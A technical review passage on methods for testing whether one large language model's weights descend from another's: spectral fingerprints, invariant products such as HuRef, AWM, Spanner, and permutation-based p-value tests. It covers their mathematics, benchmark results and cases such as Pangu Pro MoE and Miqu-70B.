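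The older standard-deviation profile also separated these two groups perfectly. However, nearly all the shared-base pairs involved ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so neither result shows what would happen after trillions of further training tokens.

Chen and colleagues claim that spectral energy distinguishes models in the same series from models by different developers better than the standard-deviation profile does, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.66. This helps identify who made a model, but it can be a drawback in a lineage test, because models of different sizes in a series often share a recipe but no weights. The scores may also be fragile. Adding a little random noise cut the score for Mistral-7B and the related Mixtral from 0.868 to 0.426, though Chen and colleagues describe the method as robust.

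He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use the spectrum's shape instead of its total size. They take the largest singular values of each gate projection, usually 128 of them, and divide each by their sum to get proportions p₁, p₂, and so on. The layer's feature is

f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which is roughly the number of directions that matter. Two equal singular values give f = 2, while proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. He and colleagues then average f within eight segments of the model's depth, so the whole fingerprint is eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared Pearson correlation of their fingerprints.

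On an initial set of 29 pairs, ordinary descendants scored at least 0.973 and pruned, quantised or distilled variants at least 0.911, while unrelated pairs scored at most 0.229. The distilled variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also inherits Qwen weights, so it doesn't test whether the method can tell distillation from descent.

The results were weaker on a larger set of 120 pairs. A threshold of 0.9 flagged 27 of 30 related pairs, but also 4 of 90 unrelated ones. If the eight numbers were independent random values, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur in about 1 in 3,000 pairs. The much higher rate among unrelated pairs suggests that unrelated models share trends across depth in their gate projections too.

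Performance also depended on how many singular values He and colleagues kept. With false positives held to 1%, the test detected 43% of related pairs using 128 values and 83% using 64. They compared these settings on the same 120 pairs, so the 83% is probably optimistic for new models. Deliberate changes can weaken the fingerprint. Changing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gate matrices by 2% of their norm, along four dominant directions, cut its similarity to its parent from almost 1 to 0.65 and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 12%.

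### Putting directions back in

Other tests keep some of the directions that a spectrum leaves out. Chen and colleagues' second score, subspace alignment, compares the 256 strongest output directions of corresponding matrices. It focuses on the worst-matching directions and layers, so it is sensitive to small changes. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of example answers, its alignment with the original was 0.976 after training on 10% of the data and 0.889 after training on all of it.

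This score is better at measuring how much a known descendant has changed than at establishing descent. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits alone reduced its alignment to 0.357. Chen and colleagues report the score only for pairs with a shared base, so their results don't show how low a score must be before a relationship becomes doubtful.

Thakur and Khoury's centred residual signature is a more direct test of descent. In each block, they multiply the MLP's input and output matrices to get

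M = W_out W_in,

ignoring the non-linear function between them. M maps the residual stream back to itself. If someone reorders the hidden units with a permutation P, the product becomes W_out PᵀP W_in, which is still M because PᵀP = I. Rescaling the units cancels in the same way.

Even independently trained models have something in common in M, because training tends to give it a component proportional to the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury remove this component by writing

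M = (tr(M)/d) I + E,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the stream. They keep only E, match up the two models' blocks, and average the cosine similarities of their E matrices.

Removing this part is similar to subtracting the mean from normalisation weights. Suppose one model's M has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), and the other's has rows (5, 0) and (−1, 3). The two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Subtracting 4 from each diagonal entry leaves rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) for the first model and (1, 0) and (−1, −1) for the second. This lowers the similarity to 0.

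Thakur and Khoury tested the signature on GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The 21 related pairs included fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models. The 24 unrelated pairs included three distilled students that started from new random weights.

| Suspect model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 0.937 |
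| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independent | 0.003 |

The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855, and the highest for any unrelated model was 0.004. The distilled students are a useful but weak check that the signature tracks inherited weights and not copied behaviour. There were only three, and distillation raised their agreement with the teacher's top prediction by just 1.4 percentage points.

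The method also worked on public models. Compared with LLaMA-2-7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna-7B 0.996 and CodeLlama-7B 0.336. Seven independent models with similar architectures scored below 0.001. Thakur and Khoury give two inconsistent figures for one of them, OpenLLaMA-7B, but the higher figure is still only 0.0004, less than 1/800 of CodeLlama's score.

Comparing signatures requires models of the same depth and width, and a match can't show which model came first. Extensive further training also weakens the signature. CodeLlama had about 520 billion tokens of continued pretraining, according to Zeng and colleagues. If Pangu did start from Qwen, its 13 trillion tokens would be 25 times as many, and the CodeLlama result doesn't show how much of the signature would survive that much training.

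## Weight fingerprints that ignore reordering, rescaling and rotation

Thakur and Khoury's signature does not depend on the order or scale of an MLP's hidden units, but leaves out the attention matrices. HuRef, AWM and Spanner apply the same idea to more of the model. On a benchmark of 150 pairs, AWM separated every related pair from every unrelated one, and Spanner missed two. But the benchmark is too small to show that false positives are as rare as the AWM paper claims.

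### The symmetries of a transformer

The table lists the main changes that leave a transformer's outputs the same.

| Part of the model | Change that leaves the outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Hidden units of an MLP | Reorder the units, or multiply a unit's row of U by a number and divide its column of D by the same number |
| Attention heads | Reorder the heads |
| Query and key matrices of a head | Change the coordinates of the queries, and make a compensating change to the keys |
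| Value and output matrices of a head | Change the coordinates of the values, and undo the change in the output matrix |
| Normalisation weights | Multiply them into the next matrices and set them all to 1 |
| Residual stream | Reorder, flip or rotate its channels, and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it |

Some models allow fewer of these changes than others. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change of coordinates inside a head must preserve these rotations, so it can do little more than rotate or rescale the same pairs. Models such as Qwen3 also normalise their queries and keys, which restricts the changes further.

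Even so, the hidden units in a single block of Llama-3.1-8B have 14,336! possible orders, a number with more than 53,000 digits. All the resulting files contain the same model, so a fair lineage score should be the same for each of them. Otherwise the score partly measures how someone stored the weights. People have ordinary reasons to store weights differently. For example, the compression method SliceGPT rotates the residual stream before deleting some of its channels.

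A fingerprint can also discard too much information, as the standard-deviation profile does. The aim is to remove the effects of reordering, rescaling and rotation while keeping as much other information as possible.

### HuRef: products in which the symmetries cancel

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, first joined all of each model's weights into one long vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored at least 0.995 against it, and four independent models with the same architecture scored about 0.015 or less.

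They also argued that a model can't move far from its base by this measure and still work. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty for staying similar to the original, its average benchmark accuracy was 40% at a cosine of 0.97 and 33% at 0.87, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning. But this only shows that forcing the weights away damages a model. Long training can move them much further without harm. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of only 0.51 between Llama-2-7B and Llemma, a usable mathematics model.

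The direct cosine also depends on how the model numbers its units, so Zeng and colleagues looked for products of matrices that don't. Write a token's vector x as a row, so that its query is xW_Q and its key is xW_K. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the attention score between tokens i and j is then proportional to

(xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ.

The two matrices affect the score only through their product. Suppose that C is any invertible matrix, and replace W_Q with W_Q C and W_K with W_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is

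(W_Q C)(W_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

For example, let W_Q have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let W_K have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their product W_Q W_Kᵀ has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). Now let C have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new query matrix has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the new key matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both matrices have changed, but the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix is the same.

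This product still depends on the order of the residual stream's channels. To remove that dependence, Zeng and colleagues multiply by token embeddings on both sides. If X holds the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens, one per row, the three fingerprints of a layer are

M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,

M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ,

M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ,

where W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's input and output matrices. Reordering the channels with a permutation P turns X into XP and W_Q into PᵀW_Q, and the two changes cancel because PPᵀ = I. The same happens on the other side. Each fingerprint is now a table with a row and a column for every chosen token. In M_a, an entry is roughly how strongly one token would attend to another if the layer received their bare embeddings.

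To choose the tokens, Zeng and colleagues run the model's tokenizer on a large, fixed collection of text and keep the 4,096 rarest tokens that occur at least once, because later training should change rare tokens least. Every table is therefore 4,096 by 4,096, whatever the model's width. They compute the three tables for each of the last two layers and compare models by the cosine similarity of these tables.

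Most fine-tunes of LLaMA-7B scored above 0.99. Two models with further pretraining in Chinese and extra Chinese tokens scored 0.94 and 0.91, and BiLLa, which also had further pretraining in a new language, scored 0.83. The four independent models of the same architecture scored at most 0.03.

Zeng and colleagues also trained four small models on the same batches of data, varying only the random seed. The models scored 0.02 against each other, so identical data did not produce matching fingerprints. In another small training run, the cosine between checkpoints 50,000 steps apart was 0.56 early in training and 0.94 near the end. A descendant of an early checkpoint would therefore be harder to match to the finished base model.

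Among 24 independently trained models, most pairs had HuRef scores near zero, but OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B scored 0.46. Two sizes of Galactica scored 0.18, as did GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B. Cancelling the symmetries probably contributes to these higher scores. Independent models number their channels differently, which keeps the direct cosine between their weights near zero. A table of relations between tokens doesn't depend on that numbering, so models that learn similar relations can have similar tables. A HuRef score of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of descent when both models come from the same series.

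HuRef is short for "human-readable fingerprint", because its last step converts the tables into a picture of a dog. Developers could publish the picture without revealing their weights, and related models should produce similar dogs. In their slides on *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that 72 people identified models from the pictures with 95% accuracy. They also propose a cryptographic proof that a developer computed the picture honestly. They acknowledge that the image generator sometimes produces similar dogs for dissimilar models. An inspector who has the weights can compare the tables instead.

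### GhostSpec: singular values of the products

Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, uses two of the same products, W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, but keeps only their singular values. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these, so GhostSpec needs no tokens. It rescales the largest singular values in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between layers of the two models. It then pairs up the layers in order, with a penalty for each layer it skips, and converts the average difference into a similarity between 0 and 1.

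This score reached an F1 of 0.987 on 55 pairs. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a test detects with the share of its positive results that are correct. A simpler version that correlates the average singular value across layers reached 0.973. Both figures are probably optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same 55 pairs.

They also tested Pangu Pro MoE, the Huawei model at the centre of the 2025 dispute. It scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 against a mathematics fine-tune of that model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a known relative, scored only 0.87 against Qwen2.5-14B. These scores are better evidence for the accusation than the standard-deviation profile, because Pangu scored 0.35 or less against the four models outside the Qwen2.5-14B family.

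It is still not conclusive. In the same comparison, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, although they come from different developers and nobody suggests they share weights. This looks like another case of unrelated models having similar spectra. Wang and colleagues describe a potential connection that needs further evidence.

### AWM: restoring the order first

Boyi Zeng and Zhouhan Lin, who had worked on HuRef, later developed AWM ("accurate weight-matrix fingerprint") with other colleagues. AWM matches the stream's channels in one model to those in the other, then compares the query and key matrices directly, rather than multiplying different matrices together to cancel the order of the channels.

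The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and keep only their rows in the two embedding tables. Each column now describes one channel of the residual stream.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other.
3. Find the one-to-one matching of columns that gives the largest total similarity, ignoring signs. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.
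4. Record the sign of each matched pair, since a channel may have been flipped.
5. Apply the matching and signs to one model's query and key matrices, compare them with the other model's in each layer, and average the results.

For example, suppose there are two channels. The first column of model A has cosines of 0.1 and −0.9 with the two columns of model B, and the second has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. The absolute values of the matched cosines add up to 0.3 in the stored order and 1.7 if the columns are swapped, so AWM swaps them and flips the sign of model A's first column.

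If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM solves another assignment problem to pair the layers. The models don't need the same tokenizer, although Ritch describes AWM as limited to models that share one. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, about 100 shared tokens were enough.

The query and key matrices may still differ by a rotation inside the heads. AWM handles this with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a transposed query matrix after step 5, with one row for each of the m channels of the stream. Its kernel is

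K = XXᵀ,

a table of the dot products between every pair of rows. If a rotation R turns X into XR, the kernel becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which is still XXᵀ. For two models with kernels K₁ and K₂,

CKA = tr(K₁HK₂H) / √(tr(K₁HK₁H) · tr(K₂HK₂H)),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, with 1 standing for a column of ones. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column means. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between the two kernels after centring.

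A version of the shared-mean effect inflates ordinary CKA. The diagonal entries of a kernel are squared lengths, so they are large and positive in every model. For two unrelated random matrices with m rows and n columns, these entries alone give a CKA of about n/(n + m), or 0.5 if the matrices are square.

AWM therefore uses an unbiased version. It sets the diagonals to zero, giving tables K̃₁ and K̃₂, and replaces each trace in the formula with

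tr(K̃₁K̃₂) + (1ᵀK̃₁1)(1ᵀK̃₂1) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) − (2/(m − 2)) 1ᵀK̃₁K̃₂1,

using the same model's table twice in the denominator. The last two terms correct for the means. Unrelated matrices now score about zero on average. The correction matters a great deal in practice: with ordinary CKA, fine-tuned models scored 18 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, and with unbiased CKA they scored 356 above it.

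Zeng and colleagues tested the method on five models by reordering channels, flipping signs, rescaling the weights, and rotating the queries and keys. Every altered copy scored 100% against its original.

They say general rotations of the residual stream don't preserve the outputs, because each channel has its own normalisation weight and a rotation mixes the channels. Ritch does count these rotations as a symmetry. Both are right under their own assumptions. Once the normalisation weights are folded into the next matrices, every channel has a weight of 1 and a rotation preserves the outputs. AWM's column matching covers only reordering and sign flips, so it ignores fewer symmetries than Spanner does.

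### AWM's results on 150 pairs

Zeng and colleagues also tested the standard-deviation profile on these 150 pairs. Sixty of the pairs are related, ten for each of six ways of making a descendant. For the 90 unrelated pairs, they took ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, and compared every model with the others of its size, which gave 45 pairs per group.

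| Method | AUC | Related pairs detected with false positives held to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spanner | 0.991 | 97% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% |
| Direct cosine of all weights | 0.860 | 43% |

REEF, which compares activations instead of weights, had an AUC of only 0.778. HuRef did worst on continued pretraining, where it detected five of the ten pairs.

AWM's similarities for related pairs varied widely. Zeng and colleagues report most of them as standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, but they also give some as percentages, so the rest can be converted to approximate percentages.

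| Pair | How the developers made the descendant | AWM similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | over 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning | 99.95% |
| Llama-2-7B and Llemma | Continued pretraining | 71% |
| MiniCPM-2B and MiniCPM-MoE | Upcycling | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Continued pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens | 38% |
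| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B | Pruning and distillation | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | Pruning and distillation | 4% |
| Most similar unrelated pair | None | 1.5% |

All ten models trained with reinforcement learning scored almost as high as exact copies would, which fits the tiny changes Shiromani measured. The Qwen2.5-Coder result is more impressive because, even after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, the model's similarity to its parent was about 25 times that of the most similar unrelated pair. By contrast, HuRef's score for Qwen2.5-Coder was within 0.6 standard deviations of the average for unrelated pairs.

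One likely reason for the difference is that each of HuRef's tables is a product of four matrices, the embeddings twice and two others. If training left each matrix with a cosine of 0.8 to the original, and the changes were random, the product would have a cosine of about 0.8⁴, or 0.41. AWM's kernel multiplies a matrix by itself, so its cosine would be about 0.8², or 0.64. AWM also averages over all layers, whereas HuRef uses only the last two layers.

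The perfect AUC depends on a small gap between related and unrelated pairs. Llama-3.2-1B, the lowest-scoring related model, scored 4%, only about two percentage points above the highest-scoring unrelated pair, which was two OpenLLaMA versions of the same size. The benchmark has no unrelated pair that combines an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one. For such a pair, AWM would search for the best matching of layers, which tends to raise the score even when the models are unrelated. The 4% result is therefore hard to interpret without unrelated pairs that differ as much in size.

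### How rare are false positives?

Zeng and colleagues claim a "near-zero" risk of false positives because all 90 unrelated pairs scored lower than every related pair. But if the pairs were independent, a test with a false positive rate of 3.3% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 90 pairs ((1 − 0.033)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 3.3%. Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without an error.

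The pairs are also not independent, because each of the 20 models appears in nine of them. An unusual property that raised one model's scores would affect all nine. Twenty models make only ten pairs with no model in common, and ten clean results would give no tighter an upper bound on the rate than 26%. The 90 pairs provide more information than those ten, but less than 90 independent pairs would.

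This uncertainty matters most for low scores. An unrelated model that scored 99% would be far out of line with the 90 pairs, whose average was below 0.5%. A score of 3% or 4% is harder to interpret, because the benchmark gives little evidence of how often unrelated models of different shapes, or newer ones with more similar training, would reach it.

### Spanner: comparing models through shared tokens

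Spanner is the method behind Ritch's distances. It combines HuRef's use of tokens with a comparison of whole sets of layers, so it can compare models that differ in width, depth and tokenizer.

Spanner first multiplies the normalisation weights into the adjacent matrices. It then finds the tokens that all the models share (13,081 for AWM's benchmark). It takes these tokens' rows from the embedding table, E, and from the table that produces the output scores, U, and subtracts the average row from each.

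For each attention layer, Ritch computes two matrices. One is the sum of W_Q W_Kᵀ over the heads, after scaling each head's product to the same norm. The other is the sum of W_V W_O over the heads. Neither sum depends on the order of the heads. For each MLP layer, Ritch computes three matrices: the product of the layer's input and output weights, as in Thakur and Khoury's signature, and two that record the directions its hidden units read from and write to. For a mixture of experts, Spanner pools the hidden units of all the experts. It then subtracts the component proportional to the identity matrix.

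Each resulting matrix F has as many rows and columns as the model has channels, so models of different widths still can't be compared. Spanner therefore converts F into a table of relations between tokens, for example

T = E F Uᵀ.

If a rotation R changes E to ER and U to UR, it changes F to RᵀFR. The new table is (ER)(RᵀFR)(UR)ᵀ, which equals E F Uᵀ because RRᵀ = I.

With 13,081 tokens, each table has 171 million entries. Spanner compresses each table to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves dot products. In Ritch's checks on seven pairs, the compression changed the distance by less than 0.001.

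Each layer is now a long vector, and the vectors of all the layers of one type span a subspace, just as two arrows from a point span a plane. Spanner measures the angle between the two models' subspaces. If P_A and P_B are the projections onto them, and r_A and r_B are their dimensions, then

cos D = ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ / √(r_A r_B),

where ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ measures how many dimensions the subspaces share. (Spanner adds the values for attention and MLP layers before dividing.) Identical subspaces have a distance of 0, and subspaces at right angles have a distance of π/2, or 1.571.

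Removing four of a model's 28 layers leaves 24 shared dimensions, so the cosine is 24/√(28 × 24), or 0.926, and the distance is 0.388, which is exactly what Ritch measured. Duplicating layers adds no new directions and leaves the distance at 0. Reordering the layers also leaves it at 0, even though this would normally wreck the model.

### Merges, edits and the training clock

Ritch made various changes to known models, mostly Qwen3-1.7B, and measured the results.

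| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Reordering, rescaling or rotating the weights | less than 0.00001 |
| Duplicating eight layers | less than 0.00001 |
| Fine-tuning for 10 steps | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuning for 100 steps | 0.018 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.020 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.528 |
| Giving the base model the chat version's embeddings | 0.199 |
| Joining the chat version's first 14 layers and embeddings to the base model's last 14 layers | 0.156 from chat, 0.242 from base |
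| Adding 1.5 times the chat version's update to the base model | 0.148 from chat, 0.430 from base |
| Merging the model with three fine-tunes by TIES, a recipe that resolves conflicts between their updates | 0.183–0.225 from each parent |

The base and chat versions are 0.287 apart. Adding 1.5 times the update to the base gives a model that measures 0.430 from the base, which is 1.5 times 0.287, and 0.148 from the chat version, which is close to half of 0.287 (0.144). Distance along a straight line through two related models therefore behaves much like ordinary length.

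When changes affect different parts of the model, the squares of the distances add up instead, as in Pythagoras's theorem, because changes to separate layers are at right angles to each other. For the model joined from two halves, 0.156² + 0.242² is 0.083, and 0.287² is 0.082.

The embedding swap changed none of the 28 layers but accounted for 48% of the squared distance between the base and chat versions, because Spanner measures every layer through the embeddings. A developer who retrains the embeddings can therefore make a model look more distant from its base than its layers are.

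Ritch also used Pythia-410M's public checkpoints to test whether the distance can measure how much training separates two models. The cumulative learning rate is the sum, over training steps, of the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The squared distance from a checkpoint to the finished model was nearly proportional to the cumulative learning rate still to come, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Squaring the distance also makes sense here because the squared lengths of successive updates add if the updates point in largely unrelated directions.

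Ritch compares this to the molecular clock, which biologists use to estimate when species diverged from the number of differences in their DNA. The evidence comes from one small model, and the same distance may correspond to a different amount of training in a model with another size, optimiser or batch size. The distance also stops tracking the amount of training as it nears its maximum. Across nine pairs with continued pretraining, the median was 1.441, which is already close to that maximum.

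### Spanner's results

On AWM's benchmark, Spanner had an AUC of 0.991 and detected 58 of the 60 related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. It missed the Llama-3.2-1B pair, on which AWM scored 4%, and the disputed pair of Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B.

Ritch found that AWM's code pairs Qwen2.5-7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, not with the Nemotron model named in the benchmark's documentation. AWM's published score for the pair, essentially 100%, supports this. That score is expected for a 7-billion-parameter model after light reinforcement learning but would be extraordinary for a much smaller model. Without the mislabelled pair, Spanner detected 58 of 59.

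Ritch also ran a larger test on 117 models with documented origins. Spanner detected 82 of 83 parent–child pairs at a 1% false-positive rate when the unrelated pairs came from different labs. It again missed Llama-3.2-1B. When Ritch added pairs from the same lab with no documented relationship, detection fell to 94%. Some of those pairs may have an undocumented link, but models from one lab may also resemble each other slightly without sharing weights.

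On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Spanner rated separately trained models from the same series as closer than models from different developers 89% of the time, which gives some support to the second explanation. The differences must be small, since both kinds of pair typically score about 1.568. Ritch warns that a distance slightly below the maximum does not prove shared weights, because the compression and weak similarities between independent models can both lower it.

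Spanner is much faster than AWM for large collections. It processes an 8-billion-parameter model once, in about a minute, and then compares pairs in milliseconds, while AWM takes about 15 seconds for each pair. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 such models with each other would take 17 hours with Spanner and 86 days with AWM. Either method takes at most a couple of minutes to compare one declared base with one submitted checkpoint, and AWM is the better choice for that comparison if the checkpoint has had heavy further training.

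## Tests that give a p-value for independence

AWM's 90 unrelated pairs are too few to show that false positives are rarer than a few per cent. Zhu and colleagues instead shuffle one model's hidden units and check whether the original order fits the other model better than the shuffled orders do. For independent models trained in the usual way, the probability of a false alarm follows from the design of the test, so the tester needs no reference pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of public models. However, reordering a model's units can hide a relationship or fake one.

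### Shuffled copies

For example, a small network might have three hidden units with incoming weights 2, −1 and 3, and a suspect network might have three with weights 2.1, −0.8 and 2.9. The squared distance between the two lists is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Of the six possible orders of the first network's weights, this one gives the smallest distance, and the next smallest is 1.66.

Random initialisation draws every unit in the same way, and training then treats all the units alike. If the networks are independent, each of the six orders of the units was equally likely to end up in the file, so the stored order had a 1 in 6 chance of being the closest. The p-value is therefore 1/6.

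Real models have far too many orders to try them all, so the tester draws T shuffles at random and scores each one against the second model. If k of the shuffled copies match at least as well as the original, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

This takes no retraining, because a shuffled copy is exactly what training would have produced from a shuffled initialisation.

Zhu and colleagues first did this with 99 shuffles, using the distance between all the weights as the score. Even if the original scores better than every shuffled copy, the p-value can't fall below 1/100. This is a problem when testing many models, because one or two of the 141 independent pairs in their experiment would be expected to reach 0.01 by chance. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, each followed by a comparison of about 7 billion weights.

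### The two assumptions

The argument requires the initialisation to be invariant, meaning that a shuffled set of starting weights is as likely as the original. It also requires the training procedure A to be equivariant:

A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)),

where θ⁰ is the initialisation and π is the shuffle. In words, shuffling before training gives the same model as shuffling afterwards. Standard initialisations meet the first condition. Common optimisers such as Adam meet the second, because they apply the same update rule to every unit.

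A learning rate that depended on a unit's position in the file would break the second assumption. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also breaks it if A includes the exact list of units switched off. But Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-value is still valid if the dropout procedure treats all units alike on average.

Only one of the two models has to satisfy these assumptions, so an inspector can rely on the public base to meet them and needn't trust the developer's account of how the submitted model was trained. If the developer randomly shuffled the units after fine-tuning, the test will probably miss the relationship, but the shuffling won't cause a false alarm.

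There are other ways to work out what results to expect by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) bases exact tests on the order of the training data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) instead simulates untrained models, and finds that the correlations across about 2,500 pairs of independently initialised models closely follow a normal distribution centred on zero. But untrained models haven't learned anything in common, so this may understate how similar two independent models become after training. Shuffling avoids this problem because each shuffled copy keeps everything the model has learned.

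### Matching rows

Zhu and colleagues remove the 0.01 floor with a score whose chance distribution is known in advance. For each block, the test works as follows:

1. Take the up projection, which has one row per hidden unit, from each model.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every row in one matrix with every row in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the largest total similarity. This is the same kind of assignment problem that AWM solves for channels.
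4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the matched order and the stored order.
5. Convert the correlation to a p-value.

If dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its match's position, and h is the number of units, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

When the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, whatever the models have learned. The quantity t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) then approximately follows Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom, so the test doesn't require shuffles.

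Suppose there are five units and the test matches units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, t is 3.58 and the approximate p-value is 0.019. The exact p-value is 5/120, or 0.042, because five of the 120 possible orders do at least this well (the stored order and the four that swap two neighbours). The approximation is poor for five units but good for thousands, at least at ordinary significance levels.

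In a large model, even slight agreement gives a tiny p-value. With the 14,336 units of a Llama-3.1-8B block, r for independent models varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.008. If only 5% of the rows were matched to their true counterparts and the rest at random, r would be about 0.05 and the p-value about one in a billion. This is probably why the test still works after long further training.

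For a perfect match, the formula divides by zero and gives a p-value of 0, although the true probability is 1/(14,336!). The exact size of such extreme p-values therefore means little.

### Combining the blocks

A developer could shuffle the units in one block without affecting any other block, so the p-values from different blocks are independent when the models are. Zhu and colleagues combine them by Fisher's method, which computes

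X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, where L is the number of blocks. Two blocks with p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 give a combined value of 0.031. If all 32 blocks of a model had a p-value of 0.10, which is unremarkable for any one of them, the combined value would be about one in 60 million.

### Results on public models

The 21 models in the main experiment all have the Llama-7B architecture and come from six separately trained base models. Zhu and colleagues ran the matching test on the up projections and again on the hidden units' activations, the values the units produce when the model processes text. Both versions gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related pairs. For the independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

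The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama-2-7B. Output divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, so a more negative logarithm means more similar outputs.

| Model | Relationship to Llama-2-7B | Log of output divergence | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from matched rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | independent | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | independent | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
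| OpenLLaMA-7B | independent | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | descendant | −10.87 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama-7B | descendant | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | descendant | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Output divergence doesn't work as a test here. LLaMA-7B is independent of Llama-2-7B, yet its outputs are more similar to Llama-2-7B's than those of any descendant in the table. Shuffling can't fix this, because it doesn't change a model's outputs. Tests on the weights still detect Llemma's ancestry despite its long further training.

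Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, which an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024. According to Xu and colleagues, Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it was an internal model that a business partner's employee had leaked. Compared with Llama-2-70B, Miqu had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test doesn't show which model came from the other, but Meta had published Llama 2 six months before the leak.

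### A test that survives reordering

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models whose hidden units someone may have reordered. It matches the hidden units of the two models twice, once by their gate projection activations and once by their up projection activations, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two matchings.

Suppose the gate activations pair unit 1 of the base with unit 7 of the suspect. If the suspect is a shuffled descendant, the up activations should pair the same two units. A developer can't easily prevent this, because the model multiplies each unit's gate and up values together. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, reordering one projection without the other changes the outputs.

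The robust test also works against other disguises. Rotating the residual stream of Llama-2-7B and changing its normalisation weights lowered HuRef's scores against the original to about 0.1, close to those of unrelated models. The row-matching test on the up projections also failed, with a p-value of 0.52. The robust test still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, because these changes don't alter the hidden units' activations.

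However, nobody has proved that the result is a true p-value. Shuffling a model's units changes both matchings in the same way, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would agree by chance. Independent models might also learn some similar units, which would make the matchings agree without shared ancestry.

The evidence is therefore empirical. Across the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. This supports treating a value below 0.05 as a one-in-twenty event for independent models, but it is little evidence of how often they would score below a much smaller threshold, such as one in a million.

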